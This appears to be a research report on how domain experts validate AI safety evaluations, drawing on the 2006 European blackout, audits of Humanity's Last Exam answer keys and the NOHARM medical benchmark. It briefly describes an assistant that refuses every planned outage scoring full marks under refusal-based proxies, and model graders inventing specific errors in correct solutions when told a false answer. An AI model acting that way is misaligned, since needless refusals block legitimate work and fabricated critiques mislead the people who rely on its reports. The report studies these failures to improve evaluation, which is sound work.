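# Expert validation in safety evaluations of AI for medicine, chemistry and power systems

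## What experts contribute to a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is a test of how much harm an AI system could do in a particular use. Evaluators write test cases, each a single question, scenario or task, put them to the system and grade the responses. They then base a claim on the grades, for instance that a hospital can let the system draft discharge letters as long as a doctor reads each one before it goes out. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft guide from the US standards agency, treats such testing as a source of evidence that a system meets its goals with as little negative impact as possible. It leaves the choice of methods open because they differ so much between fields.

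People who run AI safety tests in medicine, chemistry or power engineering often cannot tell a good response from a dangerous one. They turn to domain experts, such as cardiologists or grid operators, who have the training and working experience to judge work in their field. In expert validation, these experts check an evaluation's test cases, answers, severity ratings or grades.

### Safety claims and capability scores

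A capability score records how often a system succeeds on a set of test cases, but a safety claim is about the harm that follows when it fails. Suppose two assistants each answer 95 of 100 cases correctly. One fails by advising against five pieces of work that would have gone well, the other by approving five that would black out a city. To separate them, an evaluator has to know how bad each error would be, and whether the 100 cases resemble the ones that people in the field face. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, makes a related distinction between mean accuracy, which suits questions about typical performance, and worst-case statistics, which suit risk assessment.

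In some safety tests, an accurate answer is a hazard. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites one in which Google asked domain experts whether two of its Gemini systems could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### An example: taking a power line out of service

A utility might want to switch off a high-voltage line for one night so that a crew can work on it. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, notes that owners normally schedule such outages months or years ahead, often for times when the system is under less stress. An assistant built on a language model could use the request, the forecasts and a map of the network to advise the utility's planner whether to go ahead.

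Every answer depends on the N-1 criterion, the rule that the grid must be able to lose any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, without setting off a chain of further failures. Switching off a line uses up part of the grid's safety margin, so the planner has to check whether the remaining lines could carry the load if one of them also failed.

The assistant is invented, but a similar situation arose on the evening of 4 November 2006, when the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double 380-kilovolt line so that a ship could pass down the river Ems. About half an hour later the grid of continental Europe broke into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. The *Final Report* by UCTE, the association of the continent's grid operators, reconstructs the evening almost minute by minute and is a good guide to what a test case about a planned outage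 would need to contain.

### Writing a realistic case

A competent non-expert, such as a software tester who has read a textbook chapter on the N-1 criterion, would probably write a tidy test case with one power line, its rating, a load forecast and a date. Such a case lacks realism because it doesn't closely resemble what the system would encounter in use.

In 2006 several other pieces of equipment were already out of service for maintenance, as was usual at a weekend. E.ON Netz had agreed with the neighbouring operators to start the outage at 1 a.m. on 5 November, but on 3 November the shipyard asked for it to start three hours earlier. E.ON Netz told the neighbours about the change only at 7 p.m. on 4 November. By then the auction rules no longer allowed them to reduce electricity trade between Germany and the Netherlands as planned. A tester who has never worked in a control room has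 little reason to include a second operator in a test case, let alone one who learns of a change late.

People in the trade know that much of outage planning is such coordination. NERC's *Standard IRO-017-1 — Outage Coordination*, a reliability standard for North America, requires regional coordinators to define how they will resolve conflicts between outages. Under CAISO's *Outage Review and Coordination* (2024), staff in California review the next day's planned outages and settle any changes with neighbouring coordinators.

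Gaikwad (2026) points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that if developers leave a harm out of a predefined test set, no amount of searching within that set will reveal it. If no test case contains a rescheduled outage, an assistant can get a perfect score and still handle every rescheduled outage badly.

### Fixing the right answer

Graders mark the responses against an answer key, which is a set of reference answers. For the outage, the key may need a fuller answer than the yes or no the tester would expect. Under NYISO's *Outage Scheduling Manual* (2019), New York's grid operator defers, postpones or cancels a requested outage if a further failure would break its reliability criteria, and it offers other dates when it postpones or cancels one. The right answer may therefore be "not then, but on Tuesday night", or that nobody can say until someone has run the N-1 calculation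 with that evening's flows.

The answer key can depend on facts that a non-expert would never think to look up. In 2006, the line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf had relays at both ends, which would disconnect it if it was overloaded. The relay at the E.ON Netz end was set to act at 3,000 amperes, and the relay at the end owned by the neighbouring operator, RWE, at 2,100. Suppose a test case contains a similar line, and its current would reach 2,300 amperes after the next failure. The tester writes "go ahead" in the key because E.ON Netz's own settings allowed up to 2,550 amperes for an hour. But the relay at the far end would disconnect the line, and an assistant that warned of this would be marked wrong.

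Domain experts can still be wrong, as the staff at E.ON Netz were. According to the company, its dispatchers did not know the setting at the RWE end, although RWE stated that it had supplied it. They also assumed, without a calculation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion once the line was off. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that helps to explain such cases. In their account, expert intuition is valid where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. E.ON Netz had switched this line off several times in earlier years, but that experience teaches little about an evening with unusual flows. An expert should therefore bring to an answer key the knowledge of which calculation would settle the matter and which figures have to go into it, rather than a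 gut feeling about the grid.

### Rating the severity of errors

A severity rating is a judgement of how much harm an error would do if someone acted on it, but non-experts tend to rate an error by how wrong it looks. For example, a wrong voltage in an assistant's summary looks careless, while a 150-ampere error in the estimated effect of a switching step looks roughly right on a line that carries about 2,000 amperes.

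At ten past ten that evening, E.ON Netz joined two busbars, the conductors in a substation that the lines connect to. The staff expected this to reduce the current on the overloaded line by about 80 amperes, but simulations after the event showed that the current rose by 67. The difference of 147 amperes, about 7% of the setting at which the relay acted, was enough to disconnect the line and start the cascade. The same mistake on a lightly loaded line would probably have had no consequences, so an engineer rating the error looks first at how close the grid already is to its limits.

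Someone who judges by outcomes will mistake approving an insecure outage for a mild error, because on most nights no second element fails and nothing happens.

Needless refusals also do harm, because utilities need planned outages to maintain their equipment. Evaluators can miss this harm when they use a proxy label, a common and easily obtained substitute for an expert's judgement, such as an exam answer or the fact that the system refused. If every refusal counts as safe, an assistant that refuses all outages gets full marks even though it prevents necessary repairs.

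### Grading free-text responses

An assistant of this kind replies in paragraphs, which rarely match an answer key word for word. Graders therefore use a rubric, a list of criteria for what a response should and should not do, often with points attached. Someone still has to decide whether the response meets each criterion.

A response such as "No line exceeds its limit, so the outage can go ahead" looks fine to a non-expert because it uses the right vocabulary and has a plausible calculation behind it. E.ON Netz had such a calculation at 21:29 on the evening of the blackout. It indicated no limit violations, but it covered only the flows on the grid as it stood, not what would happen if another element failed after the line was switched off. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* summarises research finding that experts represent a problem by its deep structure rather than its surface features.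 Here the deep structure is the second failure, which the response never mentions. Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, report something similar from industry, where experts keep finding simplified requirements, missing caveats and unacknowledged ambiguities in answers that seem technically sound.

A non-expert grader can also be too strict. An assistant might recommend going ahead with the outage on condition that certain power stations change their output to relieve the line. This is a legitimate measure, and E.ON Netz had used it several times when lines in the area were heavily loaded. If the rubric gives credit only for postponing the outage, a grader who does not know the measure will mark the response down, whereas an engineer would see that the rubric is incomplete.

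Experts do not always agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental health experts disagreed most on the most safety-critical items.

### Checking an automated grader

Evaluators often use a model grader, a language model that marks other models' responses, usually with a rubric written by experts. The grader also needs checking. Suppose the rubric for the outage requires a response to name the failure it has allowed for. A model grader may give the point for "confirm N-1 security before switching", which names no failure. It will also explain the mark fluently, and the software tester will find the explanation reasonable and accept the mark.

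In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) asked models from late 2024 for instructions for genetically engineering a petunia. Domain experts then reviewed a small sample of the plans that the model grader had passed as feasible, and downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the plan used a generic vector (the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant) where the rubric required a named one. The sample was small and the models are old, so the figure may not hold for other evaluations. But the experts kept closely to the grader's rubric, so they were applying it more strictly rather than adding standards of their own.

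The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. In specialised fields the choice of human judges matters, because a non-expert may agree with an automated grader only because both missed the same thing. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that their best model grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts. They urge developers to validate a grader against domain experts before using it.

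The experts also need some preparation for this job. In the fieldwork behind *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), the experts began to fully understand what the model grader was for only after they saw sample scores with its explanations.

### Why expert judgement becomes a bottleneck

Experts can do some of this work once but must repeat some of it for every new model. Engineers can write the outage cases, the answer key and the severity ratings in a few sessions, and later tests can reuse them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this reuse where specialists are scarce. Engineers must repeat the grading because each new model produces new responses. If there are 200 test cases, the assistant might answer each one three times because its answers can vary. If two engineers each spend ten minutes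 reading every response, each model takes 200 hours of their combined time.

Developers do not wait for expert validation. Pencharz and colleagues judged that models were already appearing too fast for labour-intensive evaluations to cover them all, and in their own procedure two experts received only five of the passed solutions for each task. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of scientific misuse risks, also had experts judge only a subset of the responses, because the cost of having them read every response was prohibitive. Providers also update models that are already in use, so old grades may describe a version that no longer exists. Expert panels are also hard to assemble, as Gren and Dobslaw found few people who know both the field and how to test.

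So evaluators limit their use of experts by taking questions from exams, counting refusals, using model graders or showing experts only a small part of the output. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that automated tests may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short, but that they cannot meet every objective. The International Network warns that once a team has decided to automate, it tends to drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score.

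Experts can contribute to a safety evaluation through five tasks: writing the cases, setting the correct answers, rating the severity of errors, grading the responses and checking the automated grader. An evaluation may include only some of this work. It may have cases that engineers wrote but no severity ratings, or a sound answer key but a grader that no engineer has checked. The rest of this report examines what an evaluator can still claim about an AI system when experts took no part in one or more of these tasks.

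## Checking that the answer key is right

Specialists can make mistakes when they write an answer key, so someone else has to check it. Checking the answer to a hard question can take as long as answering it. Humanity's Last Exam is an example of what happens when reviewers get far less time than that. It consists of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, most with short answers that a grader can compare with the key. It measures capability, not safety, but it is useful here because several groups have since audited its key.

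### Three to five minutes per question

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of questions that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, collected from specialists around the world. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Those questions went on to human reviewers.

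The reviewers had graduate degrees, so the questions received some expert validation. But the organisers asked them to spend only three to five minutes on each question, and let them approve a question even if they could not check its answer in that time. The limit is understandable, since reviewing 13,000 questions once at five minutes each takes more than 1,000 hours. A chemist could judge in that time whether a question was clear and difficult, but checking the answer might have taken longer if it meant redoing a derivation or searching the literature.

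Filtering by model failure makes a light review riskier, because a model can fail a question either because the question is hard or because the key is wrong and the model is right. Suppose, for illustration, that only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that nearly all of those passed the filter. They would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 16%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this effect in image recognition. On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult pictures, 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on pictures with suspect labels. Developers who build a safety test from the cases that current models fail should expect the same problem.

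After the release, the organisers ran a bug bounty in which outsiders could report faulty questions. They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. Scale AI notes that a backup pool supplied some of the replacements.

In July 2025 Andrew White of FutureHouse, which builds AI for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit combined human review with AI analysis of the published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the questions had incorrect or misleading answers. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

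Phan and colleagues responded with lower figures in a later version of their paper. They reported that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions in the whole test and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to make a question disputed, so the counting rule may explain much of the gap between the two groups' figures. A dissenting expert can be wrong, but even by Phan and colleagues' own figure, experts disputed more than one in six answers in these subjects after other experts had approved them.

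### Going back over all 2,500 questions

A much larger effort followed in February 2026. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-examined the whole test in two stages.

In the first stage, outside experts separately judged each question, its final answer and its worked solution. Several models then made eight attempts at each question, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence and confirmed a question only if they had positive grounds to think its wording and answer were sound, a stricter standard than finding nothing wrong. Only 668 questions, or 27%, passed.

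The second stage dealt with questions that looked faulty but repairable. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, first to the question, then to the solution and finally to the answer. Models could also propose corrections. In-house experts then chose or combined the proposals, provided the question still tested what its author intended. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

Zhai and colleagues could not settle the remaining 689 questions. Some depended on unusual assumptions or on sources that the reviewers would have had to consult, some divided the experts, and others required knowledge that the team did not have. The team published these questions with labels for the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who could resolve it. A score on all 2,500 questions therefore still relies on unconfirmed answers for more than a quarter of them.

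The repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, not engineering. Among the engineering questions that did not pass the first stage, reviewers judged fewer than 30% of the answers valid and left most of the rest uncertain. This is weak evidence of how many engineering answers are wrong, but it suggests that a team needs its own engineers before it can vouch for an answer key on a subject such as power lines.

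### What was wrong in chemistry and biology

In biology and medicine, 97% of the faults that the reviewers found in final answers were incorrect answers, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted ones. One question described a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most of the eye's muscles. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. The reviewers changed this to the midbrain, which contains the nucleus of that nerve.

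The faults in chemistry questions and answers were more mixed. Incorrect answers made up 71% of the faults in final answers, but 57% of the faults in questions were errors of notation or terminology that obscured the meaning. Such errors can be trivial, but they can also change which substance the question is about. Other chemistry questions had false premises. In one, the molecular masses were wrong, so no combination of three protein units and three lipids could satisfy the conditions. With corrected masses, the total was 101,553 daltons and the lipid matched cardiolipin, a fat found in cell membranes.

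### How far to trust the corrections

Zhai and colleagues tested several models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. Most scored between 7 and 10 percentage points higher on the revised version. The right-hand half of the table covers only questions whose wording or answer the reviewers had changed.

| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, revised (%) | Changed questions, original (%) | Changed questions, revised (%) |
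|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders do not use, so the number of wrong answers is lower. The table allows a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 on the changed questions, so if the changed questions account for the whole gain, they make up about 26% of the test. Most other models' scores give nearly the same figure. This is an upper estimate of the share of wrong answers, because it includes questions where the reviewers only fixed the notation.

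The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so it has an interest in how models score. There is no obvious sign that this biased the result. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, and four of the other six models gained more.

The models' role in the corrections is more worrying. Reviewers could re-examine a question when several strong models all failed to match the key. Models also drafted repairs, and one prompt told a model to act as final adjudicator between three candidates. Zhai and colleagues treat all of this as auxiliary evidence and say that experts made the decisions. But if a chemist based an answer on an unusual measurement and every model gives the textbook value with a fluent derivation, a reviewer with limited time may well accept the models' answer. If the chemist was right, that change makes the key worse and raises every model's score. The rise in scores therefore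 can't show that the corrections were right.

On questions with faulty wording, the models' stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points after the team fixed them. The team also takes this as support for its revisions, but a clearer question would probably make a model more confident whether or not the new answer was correct.

Reviewing only the questions that models fail also misses any wrong answer that the models share with the key. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic-centred language model, describes a review of every question that at least one strong model had got wrong. After the review, the developers removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share ranged from 0.6% in a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% in a medical one. If all the strong models had learned the same outdated dose, a question with that dose in its key would never have reached a reviewer. A better check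 would include a random sample of the questions on which the models and the key agree, and would have experts work out their own answers before seeing the key or the models' answers.

The models' influence on reviewers matters more when a correction is hard to check. For one mathematics question, the reviewers worked through small cases and found that the formula in the answer key failed, and anyone can repeat that check. Corrections in biology often depend on how reviewers interpret conflicting papers, so a persuasive model could more easily lead them to a wrong correction.

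### A second look at the physics questions

Further evidence comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study published in September 2026 of how well models can check each other's reasoning. The researchers had no particular reason to audit the test, but they needed physics questions with reliable answers. They kept the 99 text-only questions that had a single exact answer and required several steps of reasoning. When they read these closely, they found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

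The researchers set nine questions aside for a pilot and dropped another 11 while labelling the models' solutions. Some of the 11 contradicted themselves. Three described an imaginary universe too vaguely to determine a single answer. One, about metal fatigue, depended on the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that used it would have lost the point for a reason unrelated to physics.

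The group corrected the key for 14 of the 79 questions it kept and dropped another 11, so 25 of the original 90 (28%) were unfit to use as written. This is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology, but the selection was not random and the agreement may be partly luck. The 16% with faulty answers (14 of 90) is also a rough estimate because the sample is small. The true share among questions of this type could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 25%.

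Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology behind a widely used ranking of models, now lists the original Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy tests. The ranking instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions.

### What a 10% error rate does to a score

If the answer key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 100 questions, a system that answers every question correctly will score 90%. A system can score higher only by matching some of the key's errors. A hospital that requires a score of 95% before it will use a system would reject the perfect one, and might accept a worse one that had seen the key during training.

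The formula for any other system is short. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* the system's accuracy on the other questions, and *m* the share of wrongly keyed questions on which it makes the same mistake as the key. Then

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*.

If neither of two systems ever repeats the key's mistakes, *m* is zero for both. The faulty key then shrinks the gap between their scores by a tenth but doesn't change their ranking, provided that the better system is also better on the correctly keyed questions. The ranking can change when one system repeats the key's mistakes, perhaps because it was trained on the same outdated textbook that the key's writers used.

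Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 100 of them. System A answers 97% of all the questions correctly and never repeats a mistake in the key. It gets 873 of the 900 sound questions right and scores 87.3%. System B gets only 846 of the sound questions right, or 94%, but repeats the key's mistake on 40 of the other 100. It scores 88.6%, higher than A, although it has given at most 906 correct answers to A's 970. When 10% of the key is wrong, B outscores A whenever A's lead on the sound questions is smaller than a ninth of the difference in *m*, the share of wrongly keyed questions on which a system repeats the key's mistake. Here that limit is 4.4 percentage points, and A leads by 3.

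On Humanity's Last Exam, the corrections did not change the models' overall ranking, but they cut Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. Rankings have changed on other tests. *Jais 3* cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, an older and widely used exam for models, contain errors, and that accounting for them changes the order of models in the worst-affected subjects. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) points to a similar result for tests in which models translate questions into database queries.

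Individual failures matter more than the ranking in a safety evaluation, and a faulty key also misidentifies those. The key marks 127 of system A's answers wrong, but 97 of those are correct. An expert reading the failures to judge how dangerous they are would spend three-quarters of the time on mistakes in the key, and a larger share with a better system.

A model grader may not detect a wrong answer key, and may even hide the mistake by finding fault with a correct solution. Yeadon and colleagues gave models sound solutions to check, together with a false answer described as known to be correct. This raised the rate at which the models flagged errors by 58 percentage points, compared with giving them the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning. An evaluator who relied on such a grader would get a specific and convincing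 account of a mistake that the tested system never made.

System B's 40 shared mistakes are worse for safety because the key marks them as correct, so a reviewer who reads only the failures will miss them. For example, an assistant that attributed the paralysed eye to the reticular formation would have received full marks.

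## Judging realism and severity

A correct answer key does not establish whether anyone in the field would ever face the questions, or what would happen if someone acted on a wrong answer. Specialists judged both for NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), a benchmark that tests medical advice using a fixed set of cases and a scoring method. Several choices made in developing the benchmark affect what its scores mean.

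### From 4,356 requests to 100 cases

At Stanford Health Care, a primary care doctor who is unsure about a patient can send a written question to a specialist, who reads the chart and replies without seeing the patient. NOHARM started with 16,399 of these exchanges. Removing the older ones and those without a specialist's reply left 4,356. Three physicians then picked 149 cases in ten specialties that were detailed and clinically important enough.

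Specialists, where possible from different institutions, reviewed these candidates. They judged whether each case was representative and whether its recommendations were appropriate and complete. A single objection excluded a case. The final benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each specialty.

Even so, 61% of the cases needed minor changes because a detail was missing or the advice reflected one institution's habits. These were real questions that specialists had already answered, so test cases from a textbook or a language model probably need more changes if no specialist has read them.

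The editing also made some cases less realistic. The developers added clarifying facts to them because a model that gets one message and gives one reply can't open the patient's chart, as the original specialist could. The model therefore doesn't have to notice that a kidney result is missing and ask for it, which is part of a specialist's job. The developers acknowledge that these additions may have raised the scores of both models and humans.

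The physicians also chose the cases for their importance and took the same number from each specialty, so an error rate on NOHARM does not measure how often a model would err on actual requests at Stanford. All the cases are fairly low-urgency outpatient questions from one doctor to another, so they offer little evidence about emergencies or about patients who type their own questions at home.

### Rating 4,249 possible actions

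To grade free-text advice, the developers listed possible actions for each case, such as ordering a complete blood count or sending the patient to the emergency department immediately. They collected 17,278 good and bad recommendations from eight language models and merged the duplicates, which left 4,249, or about 42 per case. Physicians checked that each was medically plausible.

If none of the eight models proposed an important action and no reviewer added it, the menu would lack that action and no system could lose points for leaving it out. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped generate the menu and later took the test, so their usual wording may match the menu more easily than other systems' wording does.

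Three physicians then rated every action, for a total of 12,747 ratings. The raters were two specialists and an internist for most specialties, and three specialists for some. They used a 9-point scale that combines two older instruments, one for judging whether an action is worth doing and one for judging how bad an outcome is.

#### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness scale

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the appropriateness method in the 1980s to measure how often doctors perform procedures that patients do not need and fail to perform ones that they do. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps. Researchers review the evidence and write a list of detailed patient descriptions. A panel of physicians, often nine, then scores the procedure from 1 to 9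 for each description. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the rater cannot tell.

The panellists first score the procedures at home. Then they meet for a day or two, see how the others scored, discuss the differences and score again. The moderator does not push them towards a consensus, because the meeting is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from fatigue and misunderstanding. A procedure with a median score of 7 or more counts as appropriate, and one with 3 or less as inappropriate. A procedure counts as uncertain if its median falls in between or the panel is badly split on it.

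NOHARM's raters worked independently, without seeing one another's scores, as such a panel does in its first round. The ratings may therefore still contain misreadings that a meeting would have revealed.

Fitch and colleagues also distinguish appropriate procedures from necessary ones. A procedure is necessary only if it would be improper not to offer it and the patient has a reasonable chance of a benefit that is not small. They suggest that most of the appropriate uses of a diagnostic tool such as gastrointestinal endoscopy may not be necessary. RAND/UCLA panels rate necessity in a separate round, on a separate scale.

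NOHARM puts both judgements on one scale. A score above 7 means that omitting the action would do at least moderate harm, so 7, 8 and 9 apparently stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. A rater who is certain that a cheap blood test is worth doing, and who expects little harm from skipping it, could give it a 9 on the RAND/UCLA scale but should give it a 7 on NOHARM's. If all three raters mistakenly used the RAND/UCLA meaning, a harmless omission from a system's advice would count as a severe error.

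#### The WHO harm scale

The harm levels come from a classification that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2009. Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, reproduce its five degrees:

| Degree | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|
| None | No symptoms, and no treatment needed |
| Mild | Mild symptoms or short-term harm that needed at most a minor intervention |
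| Moderate | More than minimal treatment, a longer hospital stay, or lasting harm |
| Severe | A life-saving or other major intervention, a shortened life, or major lasting harm |
| Death | The incident probably caused the death or brought it forward |

WHO wrote these definitions for incidents that have already happened, but a NOHARM rater has to predict the harm. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a man phoned an out-of-hours service because he was vomiting and had a rash on his stomach. The physician who called back diagnosed a viral illness and arranged a prescription for the vomiting. Within 90 minutes the man had deteriorated and was at a hospital, where he died of meningococcal septicaemia, a bacterial infection of the blood. Anyone classifying the incident afterwards will put it under death. A rater who doesn't yet know the outcome has to decide whether to rate the failure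 to examine him by the worst plausible outcome or the most likely one, and the definitions include no rule for choosing between them.

Cooper and colleagues also found the WHO scale too coarse for primary care, the source of NOHARM's questions. The scale covers only physical harm and does not distinguish a few hours of observation from weeks in intensive care. Of other researchers' schemes for primary care, four treated a hospital admission as severe harm and two as moderate.

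The choice between those two labels has a large effect on a NOHARM score. In the main analysis a mild error costs 1 point, a moderate one 5 and a severe one 25, and the developers cap the total for a case at 25:

safety of a case = 1 − min(25, mild + 5 × moderate + 25 × severe) / 25,

where the words stand for the number of errors of each kind. One severe error therefore reduces the score for a case to zero, and so do five moderate ones. The developers tried other weights and found that the five best systems stayed much the same when the weights changed slightly. This supports the ranking, but it can't show that five moderate harms are as bad as one severe harm.

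### Errors of omission

An adviser makes an error of commission by recommending something harmful and an error of omission by leaving out something the patient needs. NOHARM's example of a harmful recommendation is opioids for the pain of an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. A response that never mentions antibiotics for the same infection makes an error of omission.

The developers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The models were of the same generation as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from 2025, so the error rates do not describe the best systems of late 2026. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, the developers scored an imaginary adviser who reassures every patient and orders nothing,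 and found severe errors in 37% of cases.

Someone who does nothing commits every possible omission, so the 37% also means that only about 37 of the 100 cases can contain an action that the panel considered severely harmful to omit. In the other 63, a system can make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous, and such errors make up less than a fifth of the total. Most of the difference between good and bad systems therefore probably depends on about 37 cases and on how three physicians rated a few decisive actions in each.

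The instructions to the models probably account for some of the omissions. The developers ran each model with two prompts and generally averaged the results. In one prompt, they told the model to maximise benefit and minimise harm. In the other, they told it to avoid harm at all costs and to give at most five recommendations unless more were necessary, which encourages it to leave things out. GPT-5, which already recommended few doubtful actions, became safer when a prompt made it less restrained, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became less safe.

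The developers also ran a randomized study with 101 US-licensed generalist physicians. Physicians with AI assistance scored higher than those with conventional resources. But they often left out valuable recommendations from the AI, and they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. The developers calculate that physicians who had included those recommendations would have outperformed both.

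The same rubric produced these scores, so any fault in its ratings also affects the study's results. A physician who proposed a sound action that was missing from the menu may have received no credit, and one who judged a test not worth doing may have lost points for omitting it. The study is good evidence that AI assistance brings doctors' plans closer to the panel's ratings, but it did not measure whether patients would recover faster or live longer.

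### How much agreement the ratings contain

The developers report that the raters agreed on 95.5% of the actions, meaning that all three scores fell within three neighbouring points, such as 7, 8 and 9. The figure apparently covers only actions that the panel found appropriate or inappropriate, and leaves out the uncertain ones, where disagreement is most likely.

Three raters who picked scores from 1 to 9 at random would all fall within two points of each other on about 19% of the actions, because 141 of the 729 (9 × 9 × 9) possible sets of scores are that close together.

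Raters with shared habits would agree far more often. Suppose each rater gives 90% of actions a score from 1 to 3 without reading the case, because most items on a long menu are unnecessary. All three scores would then fall in that range for 73% of the actions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa, would show how much of the 95.5% is due to habits like this.

The three-point band comes from the RAND/UCLA method. Fitch and colleagues list it as one of several definitions of agreement for a panel of nine. Nine raters scoring at random would all fall within a three-point band on only about 0.035% of items, so the same rule is a much weaker test with three raters. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* lists default rules for different panel sizes, starting at eight members.

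The scores were at most one point apart on 84% of the actions. Random raters would be that close about 8% of the time, so NOHARM's panel clearly agreed to a large extent on which actions help and which harm. Their agreement on severity is less clear. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement, although on this scale they appear to mean that one physician expects mild harm, another moderate and the third severe. Even scores of 8, 9 and 9 fall on both sides of the boundary between moderate and severe harm, and the headline error rates depend on that boundary.

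### What the unanimity rule does

NOHARM counts an error as severe only if all three raters called it severe. If one of them chose moderate, the error counts as moderate and carries a fifth of the penalty for a severe error.

Suppose three physicians judge independently, and each recognises a truly severe action 80% of the time. All three will recognise it in 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so a rule requiring a unanimous vote would downgrade almost half of the truly severe actions. If two votes were enough, the panel would recognise 90% of them.

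Requiring raters to agree unanimously that an action is severe protects against false alarms. If a menu has 100 truly severe actions and 900 moderate ones, and each rater mistakes a moderate action for a severe one 10% of the time, the number of actions labelled severe depends heavily on how the developers combine the ratings.

| Rule for calling an action severe | Truly severe actions found | Moderate actions labelled severe | Total labelled severe |
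|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters say so | 51 | 1 | 52 |
| At least two of three say so | 90 | 25 | 115 |
| A single rater says so | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Either of two raters says so | 96 | 171 | 267 |

Real raters are not fully independent. Physicians with similar training tend to miss the same things, so every rule gives a result closer to that of a single rater. The share of cases labeled as having a severe error also falls by less than the share of actions labeled severe, because a system may make two severe errors in the same case. With the figures above, at least one of the two would keep its label 76% of the time.

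The best rule depends on the claim. NOHARM's unanimity rule strengthens evidence that a system is dangerous, because every panelist agreed that the errors counted as severe were severe. But for a hospital that wants to show a system is safe, a severe error rate of 2.9% is weaker evidence than it appears, because under this rule other severe errors may have been counted as moderate.

Strict automated matching, by contrast, inflates the measured error rates. If the software misses an action on the menu because the response words it unusually, it records an omission that the system did not commit. The developers reduced this problem by accepting equivalent alternatives, such as either of two suitable antibiotics. But if the matching still missed 5% of the actions present in responses, and each of the 37 decisive cases had three actions whose omission counted as a severe error, perfect responses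 would appear to contain a severe error in 14% of those cases, or about 5% of the whole benchmark.

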